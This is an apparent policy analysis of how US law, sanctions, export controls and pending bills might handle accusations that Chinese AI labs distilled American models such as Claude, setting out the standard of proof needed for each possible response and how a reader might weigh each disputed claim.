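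A provider that names the wrong lab may lose some credibility, while the lab may lose investors and customers. If the provider considers only the harm to itself when setting its standard of proof, it will accuse too readily.

### What the law asks for

An accusation can include seven claims: that someone broke the rules (1), that the breaches were part of a single campaign (2), that the lab's people were behind it (3), that management was involved (4), that the lab trained a model on the answers (5), that this had a large effect on the model (6) and that the government knew (7). The table lists possible responses, roughly from the easiest to carry out and reverse to the most drastic.

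| Response | Claims it needs | Standard in American law | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts | 1 | Whatever the provider's terms allow | The provider reopens the account |
| Altering the service for everyone | 1 and 2, with no named culprit | None | The provider restores the old service |
| Warning other firms | 1 and 2 | No fixed standard | A correction reaches the same few firms |
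| Naming a lab in public | 1 to 3, and 4 if the accuser says the company itself did it | Defamation law, usually satisfied by an honest mistake about a well-known company | A correction rarely reaches everybody |
| Suing | 1 and 3, and often 5 or 6 for large damages | More likely than not | Appeal |
| Export restrictions through the Entity List | 1 to 3 | "Reasonable cause to believe" | A committee of agencies votes to remove the company |
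| Financial sanctions | 1 to 3, and usually 4 | Evidence in the government's file that a court would find reasonable | The government lifts them, though banks may stay away |
| Criminal charges | 1 to 3 for a named person, with intent | Probable cause to charge; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Release, but nobody can return the time served |

The Commerce Department can cut a lab off from American technology on less proof than a company needs to win damages from it, so the legal standard does not rise steadily down the table. The company has to show that its case is more likely true than not. Under its rules, the department needs reasonable cause, "based on specific and articulable facts", to believe that the lab has been involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of being involved. The Supreme Court used the same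 phrase in 1968 to describe what a police officer needs to stop someone in the street. According to Just Security, the published record on DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax already meets the department's test.

The standard is low partly because a listing is meant to prevent harm, whereas damages compensate for harm already done. But the consequences can be severe. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, applications to export to a listed company normally face a presumption of denial. The committee that runs the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so correcting a mistaken listing is harder than making one.

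Changing the service accuses nobody, so a provider can do it without proving which lab is responsible. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes how Anthropic stopped users from modifying the history of a conversation, which makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract. The change inconveniences every customer, and Anthropic has to weigh that against the harvesting it prevents.

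A warning to other firms can also leave out the lab's name. The recipient can search its own logs for the suspicious addresses and drop the matter if it finds nothing.

American law does little to stop an accuser from publicly naming a lab. A company as prominent as Alibaba would probably have to prove that the accusation was false and that the accuser knew this or recklessly ignored the truth. An accused lab may therefore decide not to sue for defamation because its lawyers expect it to lose, even if the accusation is false.

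A lawsuit can also produce evidence. If a Chinese lab defended itself, an American judge could order it to hand over its training records, the most direct proof of claim 5. But since 2021, China's Data Security Law has barred companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval, so the provider might never get them. If the lab ignored the suit, the provider could win by default without anyone properly testing its evidence.

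### A criminal conviction and what followed

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows how the standards of proof apply to an ordinary theft of AI secrets. Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network while secretly working with two technology companies in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires an intention to benefit a foreign government. A judge overturned the espionage counts because there was too little evidence of that intention, according to 72news.ru's *США ввели санкции против пяти китайских компаний из-за кражи секретов Google* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to 12 months. The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling.

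Prosecutors had a good deal of material on the government's role. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that Ding's presentations to investors stressed China's national AI policy, and that Ding applied to a Shanghai government talent programme with a plan to help China build internationally competitive computing power. No accuser has published anything comparable about an AI lab. Intent to benefit a government differs from the government's knowledge (claim 7), but the ruling suggests that either would be hard to prove in a criminal court.

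In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies over the same theft: Ding's start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake; and three firms linked to MiraclePlus (Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026)). The jury had decided only whether Ding was guilty, but the sanctions also covered the start-up's investor. The penalty is milder than an asset freeze and bars Americans from investing in or buying significant amounts of the companies' shares or debt.

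The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act applies to foreigners who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of trade secrets. The State Department first used it in February 2026, against a Russian broker and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *US Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The Act fits distillation poorly because answers sold to the public are probably not trade secrets, and Just Security advises against starting with it.

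### What officials have done about distillation

As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have listed or sanctioned any company for distillation. Zhou found no such listing by mid-October, and Hansen (2026) was still calling for one on 15 November in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The Commerce Department did add Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, and six others to the Entity List on 23 November, but over the diversion of chips to China.

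Officials have mostly responded with statements. In the White House memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios based the accusation on a statement that the government "has information indicating" that foreign entities were running campaigns, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). He promised to help American companies identify the campaigns and build defences, and to look for ways to punish offenders (Associated Press' *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026)). Helping companies defend themselves needs little proof about any particular lab, so the vague wording was probably good enough for that purpose, but it would be a poor basis for punishment.

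On 23 July, the day after Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 on Anthropic's Fable 5, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese firms conduct covert, industrial-scale attacks "that cross the line into IP theft". Taken literally, this sets a higher bar than the Entity List's rules, which do not require theft. American law also does not clearly treat a chatbot's answers as anyone's intellectual property.

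Commerce Department officials raised the issue more privately that month, when they met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some collection of American models' output could amount to theft. Private talks suit a case that rests on partial evidence, because the accuser can show its evidence to the one government able to question the lab's staff without showing every distiller how to avoid detection. The Chinese side's stated openness to acting against intellectual-property theft was a weak commitment, but Washington could have tested it by handing over the evidence on one lab. Reuters, in a story carried by The Straits Times, did not report whether the Americans brought any.

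Lack of evidence does not seem to have been the main obstacle to a listing. *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an interagency committee approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies for the Entity List in 2025, but the Commerce Department held back the listings to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. In the formula's terms, R was too high. The article does not give the committee's grounds, but an American official had accused DeepSeek in 2025 of supporting China's military and using shell companies to get restricted chips.

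Washington has reason to expect a high R. On 8 June the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies. Two weeks later China announced restrictions on 56 American entities, which Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026) describes as a likely response to the listing. China's Ministry of Commerce has also threatened countermeasures over the distillation charges, and Just Security's article warns that export controls on critical minerals would be Beijing's most effective way to retaliate.

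The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres is the one recent measure that could seriously slow the accused labs, and it requires proof of none of the seven claims. It applies to companies headquartered in China, whatever they have done. VOA cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations as saying that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all access to overseas computing power. The rule avoids the problem of attribution because a company's headquarters are easy to establish. But it treats a lab that never used Claude the same as one that copied millions of answers, so it gives neither a reason to avoid copying.

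### The bills in Congress

The House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the Commerce Department identify the foreign companies responsible for "model extraction attacks" and publish a list of them. The committee that runs the Entity List would then vote on whether to add those companies to it, and the President could impose sanctions, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the research group the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, a week after Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it. In June Huizenga proposed it as an amendment to a larger bill, and the full House does not appear to have voted on it since.

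The Senate version, from Republican Bill Hagerty and Democrat Andy Kim, is stricter. The *BLADE Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would give the Commerce Department 180 days to finish its assessment. Within 210 days, the department would have to put on the Entity List every company it found to have conducted extraction attacks or facilitated them through fraudulent accounts, along with majority-owned subsidiaries. The President would have to freeze the American assets of everyone the assessment identified, unless a waiver was in the national interest.

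The bill sets no standard of proof for the assessment. It lets officials infer from the volume and timing of requests, their concentration on particular abilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, or a match with another model's development timeline that someone was extracting a model's abilities to train another. Anthropic has published these signs, and a company that runs benchmarks can show several of them. The inference helps establish a campaign's purpose, which is part of claim 5, but officials would have no guidance on claim 3, the identity of the people behind it. The accused would have no right under the bill to see the evidence or reply before the listing, and the report to Congress could have a classified annex.

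Some of the bill's definitions are also very broad. Suppose a Berlin start-up with no connection to China pays for Claude, uses no false accounts, and trains a small chatbot on the answers, against Anthropic's terms. The bill still counts this as a model extraction attack, because breaching terms that forbid such training is enough. The start-up also counts as a "person of concern", which includes any foreign person who conducts such an attack. If the Commerce Department identified the start-up, it would go on the Entity List.

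Under the bill, a reseller in China could have its American assets frozen for knowingly helping people there get around a provider's location rules, even if no distillation took place. A transfer station in Shenzhen that sold Claude only to students would qualify for these sanctions, but it would not go on the Entity List unless it had facilitated an extraction attack. Targeting resellers makes sense because their part in a campaign is easier to prove than a lab's. A narrower bill could limit the sanctions, like the listings, to resellers that had facilitated an extraction attack.

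The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) makes a similar objection to the House version. It argues that federal sanctions should not depend on companies' terms of service, which are private contracts that vary and change often. It would instead define the offence as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's abilities. This would spare the Berlin start-up and give officials something definite to prove.

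Congress has not settled on a definition of a distillation attack. A third bill, which Harrigan and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced in October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary guidance on defending against such attacks. The institute would first have to define them and distinguish them from ordinary sharing between open models, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*. Without that distinction, people may define distillation so that it always involves fraud. Hansen, for instance, describes it as a process that uses false accounts.

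In November lawmakers circulated language from the Hagerty-Kim bill for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee and is a sponsor of the Hagerty-Kim bill, approved three chip measures for the defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not list the Hagerty-Kim bill among them. Negotiators had not yet released the final text. If it leaves out the distillation language, both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January.

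### Alibaba's lawsuit

Alibaba's dispute with the Pentagon is an example of a court reviewing an official designation, though the charge is different. On 23 June Alibaba sued over its place on the list of Chinese military companies. The court must decide whether Alibaba has the ties to China's military or defence industry that the statute describes. A ruling would not show whether Alibaba's staff queried Claude. The two matters are easy to confuse because the press reported Anthropic's accusation the day after Alibaba sued.

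*China hits back at U.S. sanctions* (Connecticut Public, 2026) reports that the listing mainly keeps a company out of American military contracts, and quotes Baidu calling its own listing "totally baseless". The Commerce Department had treated Alibaba more favourably. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced chips to the company, although none had shipped.

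In such cases American judges ask whether the Pentagon had "substantial evidence", meaning enough that a reasonable person could accept its conclusion. This is less than proof that the conclusion is more likely right than wrong, but officials can still fail the test. In 2021 the Pentagon put Xiaomi on an earlier version of the list, citing among other things the company's investment in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. A federal judge in Washington blocked the designation that March, and the Pentagon dropped it two months later. In September 2025 a judge rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons for listing DJI, the Chinese drone maker, but upheld the listing on the rest.

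Both rulings set out publicly which reasons were sound and which were not, and no distillation accusation has been examined this way. A lab on the Entity List could not easily get the same scrutiny, because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the usual form of court review. If the Hagerty-Kim bill passed, an export ban based on disputed traffic logs could be harder for a company to challenge than the loss of military contracts is for Alibaba.

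### Acting on evidence the public cannot see

Officials who want to act on classified or partial evidence can argue that better evidence will never come. The proof of claims 4 and 5 is in the lab's own files, which Beijing will not let an American investigator read, so requiring that proof before any response would rule out responding at all. Distillers also replace closed accounts within hours. If the evidence comes from an informant or an intercepted message, publishing it may endanger someone or cut off information about the next campaign.

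American courts already accept a version of this argument. Judges can read classified material that the other side never sees. But in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), after the President had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms in Oregon, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence. A lab with no property in the United States may not have that right, but officials can still give it the same opportunity.

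The main argument against secret evidence is that outsiders cannot catch mistakes in it. Outsiders found the impossible release dates in the agencies' September advisory only because the agencies had published their lists of models. The unpublished material may contain similar errors. An accused lab that doesn't know which accounts it supposedly ran cannot show that they belonged to a contractor or a reseller. Other countries may also copy the practice. China's Ministry of Commerce has accused the United States of distilling Chinese models, and Beijing could penalise OpenAI or Anthropic on secret evidence.

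How much of the evidence officials should disclose depends on the response. Secret evidence is a reasonable basis for warning cloud companies about a group of accounts, since the companies can check the warning. For an Entity List designation, officials could at least state which of the seven claims they believe and how confident they are in each, and let cleared outsiders read the file. They could also set an expiry date, after which the agencies would have to make the case again. An asset freeze does damage that an expiry date can't repair, so the argument for showing the company the evidence first is much stronger.

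Just Security's proposal partly addresses the problem by raising penalties in stages, from the Entity List to limits on cloud computing and finally to a full freeze. At each stage, the government would tell the lab what it had to do to end the penalties. This would give a guilty lab a way out, but an innocent lab would have more difficulty meeting the conditions because it would have no campaign to stop.

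### How to hold a disputed claim

It is more accurate for an ordinary reader to assess the strength of each claim separately, and to know in advance what would change that assessment, than to decide whether a lab "stole" a model.

| Claim | A reasonable view of the published evidence | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Breach of rules | Accept | Evidence that the provider had authorised the access |
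| 2. One campaign | Accept where the accuser reports a distinctive shared prompt; otherwise lean towards it | An outside review of a sample of the requests |
| 3. The lab's people | Probable where the accuser explains the link to staff; open where it only asserts one | A second provider naming the lab from its own records, or evidence of a contractor or false identities |
| 4. Management | Open, but more likely the more the campaign must have cost | A contract, a budget or a witness |
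| 5. Training on the answers | Likely for some Chinese models; unproven for most named ones | A test of the model's weights against the provider's logs |
| 6. Large effect on the model | Open | Labs' progress after providers cut off their access |
| 7. Government's knowledge | Likely for the practice in general; open for any one campaign | A document or an intercepted message about that campaign |

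General claims deserve more confidence than specific ones. Toner (2026) testified that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models, without having to establish which models were distilled from which. If a reader thought each of seven accusations 70% likely, and the cases were independent, the chance that at least one was true would be 99.98%. The true figure is lower because the cases aren't independent: one company made most of the accusations using the same methods. The reader could still consistently be nearly sure that the practice exists and unsure about any particular lab.

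A new report should change a reader's view only to the extent that it adds evidence. A finding from another provider's logs, with dates, should count for much more than a senator repeating Anthropic's figures, even if the finding gets less coverage.

Readers also need different amounts of proof for different decisions. A small firm that pastes client contracts into Kimi might read that Moonshot AI may have passed customers' requests to Claude. If switching services would cost the firm 1, and staying would cost it 4 through a leaked contract if the report is true, then a chance above 25% that the report is true is enough reason to switch. The firm would need far better evidence before telling its clients that Moonshot had stolen Claude.
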